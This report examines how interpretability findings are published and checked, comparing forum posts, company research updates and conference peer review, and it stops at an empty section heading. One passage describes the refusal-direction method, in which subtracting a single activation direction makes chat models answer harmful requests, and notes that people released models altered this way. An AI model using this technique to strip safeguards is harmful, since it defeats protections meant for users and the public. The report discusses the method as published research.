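Guessing would give 10% on the second test, so the turn-averaged features carry plenty of information. They are still clearly worse than ordinary features at identifying a particular turn, which the note attributes to ordinary features often picking up specific words. The note gives the favourable and unfavourable results in the same one-paragraph summary, which makes the trade-off easy to see. The main weakness is that a single AI model did the judging, and its preferences between descriptions may not match what a human investigator needs.

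### Does the warning survive in citations?

Anthropic repeats the lab-meeting warning when it links to an issue from its main website, as in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates August 2024* (2024). Other writers have no obligation to do the same. The cases above include five places where someone cited a preliminary result:

- Bloom told readers that Anthropic had "published useful advice (especially ghost gradients)". He didn't mention that Anthropic had asked people to treat it as informal.
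- Google DeepMind's team cited the "success" of Bloom's SAEs as an inspiration for its own. The sentence leaves out both Bloom's description of his post as "fairly informal" and his correction.
- Olah and Jermyn wrote that inspecting the tanh features had revealed that the team had been "led astray". Two weeks earlier, the team had only put the method aside for the time being and had been unsure why it failed.
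- Anthropic's June 2024 issue softened the verdict on tanh in one note. In another, the team repeated the original verdict without qualification.
- The same issue mentions OpenAI's variant of ghost grads twice, without a reminder that Anthropic had stopped using its own version in April.

None of the five passages repeats the original warning. Sometimes this hardly matters. DeepMind's team, for example, only needed Bloom's SAEs to work, and the SAEs did. Bloom's omission mattered more, because he told readers that a method was effective when his own code hadn't tested it properly. Jermyn worked on both the tanh experiment and the essay that cites it, so it is surprising that the essay describes the result more firmly.

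Five citations are too few to estimate how often citations omit the warnings, and most of these come from people who already know what a Circuits Update is. A newcomer can't tell from "Jermyn et al., 2024" in a reference list whether it refers to a mature paper or to a few paragraphs that the team has since revised. Authors could avoid most of the confusion by adding "preliminary note" to the reference and checking the original page for a change of view before they cite it.

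## How are Alignment Forum and LessWrong posts checked?

Forum authors write the epistemic status of their own posts. Moderators, voters and commenters do most of the checking, after the post is published.

### Who can post

Anyone can open a LessWrong account in under 30 seconds, according to LessWrong's FAQ. Moderators review a new user's first post or comment and may reject it. They also review every new post to remove spam and decide what can go on the front page. A front-page post should be relevant to the site's main interests, unlikely to become outdated quickly, and written to explain rather than persuade. Moderators can apply these criteria without checking whether an experiment was sound.

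The Alignment Forum is more selective. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, it had about 50 to 100 members in August 2021, who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. The operators usually waited to admit someone until several existing members were excited about their work, and working professionally on alignment was not enough.

Non-members could submit a post, which went up on LessWrong immediately. Within three days the operators decided whether it also belonged on the Alignment Forum, and gave rejected authors an explanation of at least one sentence. The two sites share a database, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. Rejection therefore deprives an author of some prestige and some expert readers, but it doesn't delay publication.

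As a rule of thumb, the Forum's operators welcomed anything a researcher would mention to a colleague in their lab. Anthropic sets a similar standard for its Circuits Updates, although the Forum also hosts finished research.

The operators have since considered renaming the Alignment Forum, starting a broader one, or closing it. It was still open in December 2025, when Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs both sites, listed it among its projects. Lightcone said then that it needed about $2 million for the following year and would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Its head promised to find a good home for LessWrong's content if that happened. New content on LessWrong had more than tripled in 2025, which gave moderators far more to read, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text.

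### Votes, curation and deleted comments

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Votes from users with more karma count for more. The two sites keep separate scores, so a post can be popular with LessWrong's general readers but get little support from Alignment Forum members.

The operators have called this distributed rating "peer review", with the quotation marks. It is much looser than peer review at a journal, because nobody assigns an expert to the post and voters don't have to give reasons. LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, which could mean a correct result, an interesting question or a well-written introduction. Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, so readers can upvote an objection they find useful even if they think it is wrong.

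Each week, moderators "curate" about three posts that seem especially well written, insightful, instructive or important, and email them to subscribers. The mailing list had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically over half opened the email. Curation can therefore bring an unreviewed result thousands of extra readers within days, though some of them may find its mistakes.

Authors also have some control over the discussion of their own work, whereas conference authors have no comparable power over their reviewers. With 50 karma they can delete comments on their personal blog posts, and with 2,000 they can do so on front-page posts. They can ban individual commenters too. The site sends deleted text back to the commenter, who can post it elsewhere, and records deletions and bans in a public log.

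### The annual review

LessWrong also runs an annual review, in which users reconsider posts from the previous year. Users first vote to nominate posts, then spend four weeks discussing them and writing reviews. Posts with at least one review go to a final vote, which lasts two weeks.

The voting system limits how many posts a voter can strongly support. Each voter has 500 points, and a vote of strength n uses n(n + 1)/2 of them, so a vote of 4 uses 10 points and a vote of 9 uses 45. A voter can therefore give a 9 to at most 11 posts.

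According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 for LessWrong's annual review. Only 196, or about 4% of all posts, received at least one review and finished with a positive vote total. The site chose 50 to display as the year's best. In total, 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted. At least one reviewer assessed his own post.

The review is a good way to find out which posts people still value about a year after publication. It is less useful for finding errors, because voters rate importance and the review comes so late. The ghost grads method, for example, was recommended and then dropped within three months, so a review on this schedule would have started too late to be useful.

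The rules also discourage some criticism. Any review, even a hostile one, can qualify a post for the final vote, so a critic who thinks an unreviewed post should be forgotten has a reason not to review it. But if a critical review gets enough upvotes, the site can show it alongside the post whenever it features the post again.

### From post to conference paper

Some well-known interpretability results started as forum posts and later went through conference review. One is Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum's August 2022 analysis of grokking. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, quite suddenly learns to answer new ones.

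Nanda and Lieberum trained a small transformer to add two numbers a and b modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. They found that the network had learnt to do this with trigonometry. It represents each number as a position on a circle, using sines and cosines, and combines the two with a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. It adds these scores over several values of k, so the correct remainder's total is clearly higher than its neighbours'.

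The paper appeared at ICLR in May 2023, nine months after the post, with three more authors. It described the same algorithm, and the main change was a greater emphasis on "progress measures", quantities that reveal gradual changes inside the network before its performance on new examples improves. One of them is how much worse the network does on its training data when the frequencies the algorithm needs are removed. The paper used these measures to divide training into three stages: memorising the examples, building the trigonometric circuit, and clearing away the memorised answers. It gave much less space to the post's broader and more speculative argument that sudden changes are common when networks learn circuits.

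Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted the first forum report on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in December 2022 and labelled it an interim research report. They showed that an SAE could recover features they had planted in artificial data. Their evidence was much weaker for a small language model, where nobody knew the true features.

A mostly different group turned this into a conference paper. Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and others took up the method and, with Sharkey, released a preprint in September 2023, which ICLR published in 2024. They used larger language models and tested whether the SAE's features were easier to interpret than directions found by older methods. To measure interpretability, they had one language model write an explanation of each feature and then predict from the explanation where the feature would activate. The post gave other researchers a promising method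 17 months before the conference, and those researchers supplied most of the evidence that it worked on language models.

The third example is about how chat models refuse harmful requests. In April 2024, Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues, including Nanda, reported that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. They found it by averaging the activations on harmful instructions, doing the same for harmless ones, and subtracting. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, they could remove it from any activation x:

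x′ = x − (r · x)r

The models then answered most of the harmful requests they would normally refuse. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests.

NeurIPS published the paper that December. The paper kept the post's central claim and reported tests on 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. It also compared the method with other ways of bypassing a model's safeguards and checked whether the altered models had lost other abilities. Hobbyists had started releasing models with the refusal direction removed months earlier, within weeks of the post and before the preprint was out.

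None of these papers reversed its post's main finding. They mostly added comparisons, more models and better measurements. Authors expect reviewers to ask for these, so the prospect of review may have improved the work before any reviewer saw it. But authors are unlikely to spend months developing a post that has already started to look wrong, so we can't judge from these three papers how reliable forum posts are in general.

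### The logit lens

Other posts become influential without turning into papers. In August 2020 a pseudonymous LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, described the logit lens, a simple way to read next-token predictions from a language model's intermediate layers.

A transformer has a series of layers, each of which adds something to a running list of activations. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a table of weights to get a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this final step to the activations at an earlier layer. This shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there, and how the prediction changes from layer to layer.

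The method needs no training and only a few lines of code, so readers could easily try it on their own models. Many researchers adopted it and cited the blog post in their papers. Anthropic's J-lens has a similar purpose but uses a different calculation.

nostalgebraist's logit lens assumes that early layers represent information in the same way as the last one. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues showed that this assumption fails badly in some models, where the lens gives misleading predictions. They proposed a "tuned lens", which learns a correction for each layer. This systematic test appeared two and a half years after the logit lens, even though the method was popular and easy to run. Conference reviewers might have asked nostalgebraist for results on more models, but many of the models on which the lens later failed did not exist in 2020.

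### Google DeepMind's progress updates

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its first collection of results that fell below its bar for a paper, and said Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired it. The team described the collection as a mix of early steps on larger projects, small investigations, replications and negative results, mainly for other people working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

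Arthur Conmy and Nanda's work on steering is a good example of the standard of evidence. In steering, researchers add a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations to change what it writes. An earlier forum post had made the output of an older model, GPT-2 XL, angrier by adding the difference between its activations on "Anger" and on "Calm". Conmy and Nanda ran "Anger" through an SAE with 131,072 features and found that the most active feature clearly stood for anger. Adding that feature alone produced more angry text than the original vector did for the same damage to the model's general performance.

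They then tried the same approach, with less success, on a vector that makes the model talk about weddings. Most of the SAE's features were easy to interpret, but a vector made only from the sensible-looking ones worked much worse than the original. Adding features from the opposite prompt, "I do not talk about weddings constantly", improved it, but they weren't sure why. They also warned that their SAE wasn't particularly good, since most of its features were dead. A conference paper could have included all of this, but there would have been more pressure to explain the wedding result or leave it out.

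The second update, in March 2025, was more consequential. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in what users write. They compared them with linear probes, a simple and much older method. A linear probe gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to classify the prompt:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

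Training sets the weights w and the constant b using labelled examples. An SAE probe is trained the same way, but its inputs are the strengths of a few SAE features instead of the raw activations x.

The researchers had good reason to expect the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, such as their writing style. If an SAE had a feature for harmful intent, a probe that relied on it should still work when the style changed. They therefore trained both kinds of probe on one set of prompts and also tested them on different kinds, including jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

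The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data well. A probe using about 20 features did well on prompts like its training data but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

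This test is well designed because SAEs should have an advantage at the task. But it covers only one kind of task, and improved SAEs might do better. The team cited this test and parallel work as its reasons for deprioritizing fundamental SAE research for now.

### Would a conference have been as fast?

A conference could not have published the March 2025 results as quickly. The next NeurIPS deadline was in May, with decisions in September, so the team would have waited about six months for an answer. Other groups were deciding during that time whether to keep investing in SAEs, so it helped them to hear early that a well-resourced team had changed its mind.

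Conferences do accept negative results about SAEs. In 2025, ICML published *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They tested SAE probes under ordinary conditions and when data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unfamiliar. SAEs at first looked promising for some other jobs, such as finding badly labelled datasets, but simple methods did these about as well.

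This work also started as a forum post, and its conclusion changed much more than those of the three earlier examples. A few months after the post, the team wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that its results were now "substantially more negative". The team added that it had repeatedly been "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" until it looked harder for a strong alternative to compare them with. Because the team had wanted SAEs to win, the reversal is more convincing.

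ICML's reviewers deserve little credit for this change. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found the problem themselves while turning a post into a paper, and they released the negative results as a preprint in February, before the conference announced its decisions. Anyone who read only the original post would have been left with too favourable a view of SAEs, because the correction appeared in a separate paper and a separate post.

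The preprint also shows that authors can publish quickly without a forum. Smith and colleagues could have put their results on arXiv the same week. They chose a post because they didn't think the material suited a paper. A post let them skip the literature review, combine several loosely related findings and explain their next steps. Using the forum probably saved them more time on writing than on waiting for publication. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so the two negative results are not entirely independent.

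By the end of 2025, the same Google DeepMind team had published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which urged researchers with similar goals to change their priorities as the team had, pick problems they are well suited to, and measure progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is a measurable stand-in for the real goal, as harmful-prompt detection was in the SAE tests. The post is mainly advice about what to work on, so comments from people who disagree are probably more useful than a decision to accept or reject it.

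### Do comments amount to review?

Researchers have argued about this on the forums for years. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* says that it is hard to get deep feedback on work that appears only on arXiv or the Alignment Forum. One reader questioned whether journals were any better. This reader had published several physics papers, and the only useful comment they had ever received from a reviewer was about a typo.

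The argument resumed when LessWrong's operators encouraged alignment researchers to use the annual review on posts from 2021. One experienced researcher predicted that the reviews would be disappointing. In his experience, forum commenters weren't very good at engaging with technical details, and most didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a paper. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worthwhile. He also doubted that they would catch errors, since they would have to reason more carefully than the authors. Someone else replied that reviewers could catch errors without being more careful, as long as they made different mistakes. He agreed, but still expected the reviews to be disappointing.

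He did give authors technical feedback, but mostly in private, and estimated that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work. Public comments need more explanation because they have to make sense to readers who, unlike the author, may not know the background. If other experts do the same, some posts with few comments have been read carefully, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

Other participants were more critical of conferences. One wrote that a four-month turnaround counts as good, that few reviewers are experts in alignment, and that many reviews are careless or complain about side issues. This person still wanted formal review, in a specialist journal that would pay its reviewers. They also thought that authors who ask friends for comments tend to seek too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is uncomfortable.

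These complaints are compatible. A conference guarantees that someone will read a paper, but not that they will know the subject well or write a good report. A forum doesn't guarantee that anyone will read a post, though sometimes it attracts someone well qualified to judge it.

DeepMind's first update drew a comment exchange that covered much of what a good conference review would have. Lewis Smith had tried keeping an SAE's feature directions, discarding the encoder, and calculating the best feature strengths separately for each input, which gave more accurate reconstructions. A commenter suspected that most of the gain came from many tiny, meaningless activations, and suggested setting all the small values to zero to see whether the advantage disappeared. One of the authors replied that the team's existing comparisons suggested otherwise, and that the algorithm tends to give large strengths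 to the features it selects. He also admitted that the team hadn't done a blind comparison of how interpretable the results were.

But Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, the team's list of these posts, shows only ten comments on the full update, which contains several separate studies. Discussion can also easily move away from the research. When Nanda announced a change of direction on the forum, one reader thanked him for doing it publicly, then criticised the community's "genius worship culture", naming Chris Olah. The replies turned into a debate about whether great individuals shape history.

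*An Alignment Journal*, in which the founders of the new journal set out their plans in 2026, makes the same point about forums and preprints generally. It acknowledges that distribution is extremely rapid and that a few papers get deep scrutiny, but calls the feedback "extremely uneven and illegible", with expert review often missing for all but the most popular work. The founders have an interest in saying so, since they are proposing an alternative, but their criticism fits the examples above. Popularity is also a poor way to allocate reviewers, because obscure technical posts may need checking just as much, especially if someone later builds on them.

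Another defence of the forums is that they reward people for sharing rough ideas and early results, whatever the quality of the comments. Companies do too little basic research because they can't capture all the benefits, which is one reason governments pay for it. By the same reasoning, academics share too few rough ideas and early results because these earn them little prestige. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, such work earns readers, karma and sometimes collaborators.

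For example, the 2022 SAE report's evidence on language models was probably too weak for a major conference, and the report could reasonably have gone unpublished, but other people read it and did the missing experiments. Researchers have less incentive to follow up on a post than to write one. Universities give little credit for a careful public review of someone else's post, so a rough result may stay online for years without anyone being paid, or even asked, to check it.

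## What does peer review add, and how well does it work in machine learning?

People mainly expect peer review to catch errors, filter out weak papers, improve the ones that get through, and make authors connect their work to earlier research. The evidence differs for each. The controlled experiments on catching errors come mostly from medicine, while machine learning has two unusually good experiments on filtering.

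### Catching errors

Distill's editors doubted that reviewers catch many errors, and the medical experiments mostly support their view. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three test papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

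Two of the three randomly assigned groups of reviewers received training between papers, but it made little difference. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper spotted this error, compared with under 40% of those who did not reject it.

Several reviewers should catch more errors than one. If each independently finds a random 29% of the errors, three will find about 64% between them (1 − 0.71³). The real figure would be lower, because reviewers would tend to find the same easy errors.

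Two other medical studies also found that reviewers miss errors. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to the review article *The Peer Review Process*. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* briefly describes a study in which 68% of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript didn't realise that its results failed to support its conclusions.

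The exact percentages probably don't carry over to machine learning, because medical reviewers look for flaws in clinical trials, while machine learning reviewers judge proofs, code and comparisons between methods. But the basic problem is the same, since both are usually volunteers reading a finished manuscript in limited time. The NeurIPS 2021 review form allowed for this. On its five-point confidence scale, reproduced in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), a 3 meant that the reviewer was "fairly confident" in the assessment but had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details.

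*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of what machine learning reviewers miss. The study used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers published at NeurIPS, at ICLR and in the journal TMLR for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Most were minor, but 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers had at least one that could affect how readers interpret or reproduce the results. One ICLR paper listed the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million.

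Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them, so it probably misses many real mistakes too. The average number of mistakes it flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

All of these mistakes got past reviewers, but we can't tell from the study how many others the reviewers caught. Bianchi and colleagues also didn't compare the reviewed papers with unreviewed ones, which might contain more mistakes or about the same number.

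### Filtering: two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice tested its decisions by giving the same papers to two committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They divided the reviewers into two committees, and both committees reviewed about 10% of the submissions, chosen at random. Each paper's authors replied to both sets of reviews.

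Beygelzimer and three colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. They gave each chosen paper twice the usual number of reviewers and randomly split the reviewers between two copies of the paper. They didn't tell the reviewers that a second copy existed.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
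| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If two committees each accepted a fraction p of papers by lottery, they would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them on average. In 2021 p was 0.227, which gives 35.1%. The real committees did better than a lottery, but not by a wide margin.

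The best-known result is that about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had run the process again. Acceptance is still informative, as the last two rows of the table show. In 2021, a paper that one committee had accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, about three times the 15% chance for a paper that one committee had rejected.

Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had split, and in 48% of their answers, they said the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work. NeurIPS ultimately rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered them fatally flawed. Reviewers do catch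 important errors, but whether they catch a particular error can depend on who reviews the paper.

The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One recommended 29 for a talk or other special recognition and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is partly because papers are hard to rank by quality. In a separate survey of NeurIPS authors, people who had written several papers together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

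In the 2021 experiment, some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who seemed more likely to accept their paper, and in 50 cases they replied only to the more favourable set. This could have made the two committees disagree more than they otherwise would have.

Neither experiment suggests that growth has made decisions more random. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reaches a similar conclusion about ICLR. Huang used public scores to simulate a second committee's decisions for each year from 2017 to 2025, and estimated that the two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend. These estimates may be somewhat low. When Huang tested the method on NeurIPS 2021, it predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per paper, but the real figure was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers.

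### Good at spotting weak papers

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that choose papers by counting their references, which would be consistent but not sensible. So, seven years later, they looked at what had happened to the 2014 submissions.

Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the rejected papers, 427 of which had appeared at other venues. Among the rejected papers they traced, the correlation was weak (0.22). The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

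Citations measure influence better than correctness, and a rejected paper may get fewer citations simply because it appears somewhere less prominent. The accepted papers also covered a narrower range of scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, the conclusion fits the 2021 experiment, in which the committees agreed on most of the papers they rejected.

It also supports a modest defence of peer review. On this view, review is a basic check that a paper is new, clearly written and good enough to be worth reading, even if it can't reliably pick out the best work. A reader who doesn't know the subject has no equivalent check for a forum post. But peer review can fail badly even as a basic check. *The Peer Review Process* describes SCIgen, a program that students wrote to generate nonsense papers, some of which ended up in peer-reviewed journals.

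### Improving papers

One way to measure how much review improves a paper is to compare the preprint with the published version. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, did this for 184 biomedical papers. Four people read both versions of each abstract and recorded any change in meaning.

A main conclusion changed substantially in 7.2% of the papers that weren't about COVID-19 and 17.2% of those that were. Only one abstract contradicted its earlier version. Smaller edits altered, strengthened or softened a conclusion in more than half of the abstracts. Over three-quarters of the papers had the same figures and tables, sometimes rearranged, so reviewers seldom prompted many new experiments.

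Brierley and colleagues looked only at papers that had reached a journal by the end of April 2020, a few months after most of them appeared as preprints. Papers that needed major revisions were probably still under review, and the study couldn't include papers that journals had rejected. It may therefore underestimate how much review changes papers. But authors also revise papers on their own initiative, so not every improvement is due to reviewers.

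Other comparisons found similarly modest effects:

- *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, another biomedical study, found that published versions included about 5 percentage points more of the information that readers need to judge a study. The improvement in how clearly titles and abstracts presented the findings was larger.
- *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 119 trials. The results for the main outcome differed between versions in 28% of them, but the conclusion differed in only two trials.
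- Klein and colleagues compared arXiv preprints with the journal versions in *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018). According to Brierley and colleagues, they concluded that papers change "very little". But they measured similarity of wording, and moving a single decimal point can change a conclusion.

Machine learning conferences probably change papers less than medical journals do. A journal can ask for new experiments and send the paper back to its reviewers several times, whereas a conference has to decide within a few months. But a rejected author can revise the paper for the next conference, so several rounds of review may change a paper more than a comparison of two versions would suggest. The forum posts on grokking and refusal mostly gained further tests and comparisons by the time they became conference papers, which also fits the idea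 that review adds to a finding more often than it overturns one.

### Conference reviewing in 2025 and 2026

Conferences now review far more papers than they did in 2021. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Bianchi and colleagues report that ICLR submissions rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. Each paper needs at least three reviewers, so 21,575 submissions require about 65,000 reviews. Huang's estimates, which end in 2025, suggest that ICLR decisions were no more random that year than before. The estimates measure only agreement, not how carefully reviewers read the papers.

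Some reviewers now use language models to write their reviews. Huang cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues that such models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. The models have improved a lot since then, and the share may well be higher now. Before ICLR 2026, one team withdrew its paper in protest, complaining that reviewers had used AI tools instead of reading it and had asked for experiments it already contained.

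It isn't clear how much reviewers' use of language models affects decisions. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports on a study of ICML's policies on such use, which found score differences of only 0.002 points across 24,661 submissions. Reviewers may have ignored the rules, or the models' help may not have changed their judgements much. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), an article from the same small news site, describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-generated reviews. The most consistent model gave a paper the same score in all ten attempts only 56.5% of the time. Human reviewers would surely fail such a demanding test too, but the result shows that a single machine-generated score depends partly on chance.

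A less obvious risk is that reviews stop being independent. If three reviewers consult similar models, they may all miss the same mistake. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an experiment in which nine AI judges made the same errors so often that their votes were only about as informative as two independent ones.

AI could also make reviewing more accurate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested several automated reviewers on 180 errors planted in machine learning papers. The best two found 84% of the errors in one broad category. Two smaller, freely available systems designed for machine learning papers found less than 3% of all the errors. A conference that adopts AI reviewers therefore needs to know how well its particular system performs.

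Fabricated references are a clear recent sign of careless checking. The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations across 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. One paper cited work by "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another had 15 invented references.

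GPTZero sells a tool for checking citations, so it has an interest in finding fakes. But its staff confirmed each one by hand and didn't count spelling mistakes, dead links or other errors a person might plausibly make, as The Indian Express explained in *How AI hallucinations, fake citations are creeping into scientific research* (2026). About 1% of the papers were affected. An invented reference suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up, though it doesn't make a paper's results wrong.

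### Tying work to earlier research

Anyone can check in a minute whether a reference exists, but a reviewer can notice that an important one is missing only if they already know about it. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue that mechanistic interpretability researchers left out the work of a whole older field, natural language processing (NLP), which studies how computers handle human language. Both of them had studied language models in that field.

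NLP researchers were publishing analyses of the insides of neural networks by 2016. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject, and in 2020 ACL, a leading NLP conference, gave interpretability its own track.

Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in Distill's Circuits thread, which was about vision networks. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, then the dominant approach to interpretability in computer vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that circuits were a new and important idea in computer vision. But when the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where others had spent years studying neurons, attention heads and the geometry of activations.

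The two communities had little contact. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing it, in case it helped others build dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers did not know this work existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

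One of their examples is activation patching, a way to test what a part of a network does. A researcher runs a model on one input, saves some of its activations, and inserts them while the model processes a different input. If the output changes in the expected way, those activations probably matter for the task. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda credited the technique to a paper from that year on editing facts in language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Vig and colleagues and one by Geiger and colleagues.

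Their other main example is probing, which includes linear probes. NLP researchers used probes widely from about 2016, for instance to look for a word's part of speech in a model's activations, then discovered that a probe could succeed for the wrong reasons. In some badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's representations. Researchers responded with better baselines, simpler probes, and experiments that altered the information to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

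Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that linear probes and SAEs have brought back the same debate. Researchers can find a pattern in the activations, but they still have to show that the model uses it. In 2023 the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

The lesson about baselines would have helped Kantamneni and Engels, whose early SAE results looked promising until they found stronger methods for comparison.

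Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the Anthropic team's work on induction heads as new rather than a rediscovery. Earlier researchers had mostly described attention heads one at a time, while the team explained how pairs of them work together.

### Did publishing elsewhere cause the split?

Publishing outside academic venues probably made the problem worse. If the team had submitted its early articles on transformers to an NLP conference, the reviewers would very likely have known the earlier work and asked the team to cite it. Few NLP researchers read the forum, so posts there did not reach most of them.

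But newcomers also missed earlier papers for other reasons. Many came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, drawn by concerns about existential risk from AI. Popular guides often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so new researchers didn't learn that older work existed. They might have missed the same papers even if they had published in journals.

Complaints continued after mechanistic interpretability papers began to appear at academic conferences in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote several from social media, including one from Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, that a paper had failed to engage with about five years of relevant research. They don't say which of the criticised papers had passed peer review, so the complaints are limited evidence that reviewers failed to fix the problem.

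Review can provide a basic check of novelty, but only if a reviewer knows the relevant literature. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have mostly submitted to general machine learning conferences, where a reviewer may know no more about the NLP literature than they do. Even well-chosen reviewers are unreliable at spotting earlier work. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, closely related earlier work was one of the problems that one committee found and the other missed.

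The choice of venue seems to have helped keep the communities apart, because it removed one of the few occasions when an NLP expert would have been asked to read the work. But the newcomers' backgrounds and reading lists would have separated the communities to some extent anyway.

### How the two communities came together

By 2024 many NLP researchers had started calling their own work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to incentives, because the newer community that already used the term had attracted students, millions of dollars in grants and a lot of attention. As a result, people now often use the term for any research on the internals of language models, whoever does it.

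The research has also begun to converge. Some people connected to the newer community have taken up tools from linguistics and cognitive science, and its workshops often invite established NLP researchers to speak. BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023 to bring the groups together. Saphra and Wiegreffe welcome the convergence and credit the newcomers with making the whole field more popular.

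They don't think a shared name has fully united the two groups, which still tend to publish in different places. In 2023 Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to NLP venues, where specialists would review their work. Nanda conceded on the BlackboxNLP panel that his community had tried to publish at conferences, but not at those venues. ACL's policy on preprints was one deterrent, but ACL has since changed it.

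## Have unreviewed findings held up worse than reviewed ones?

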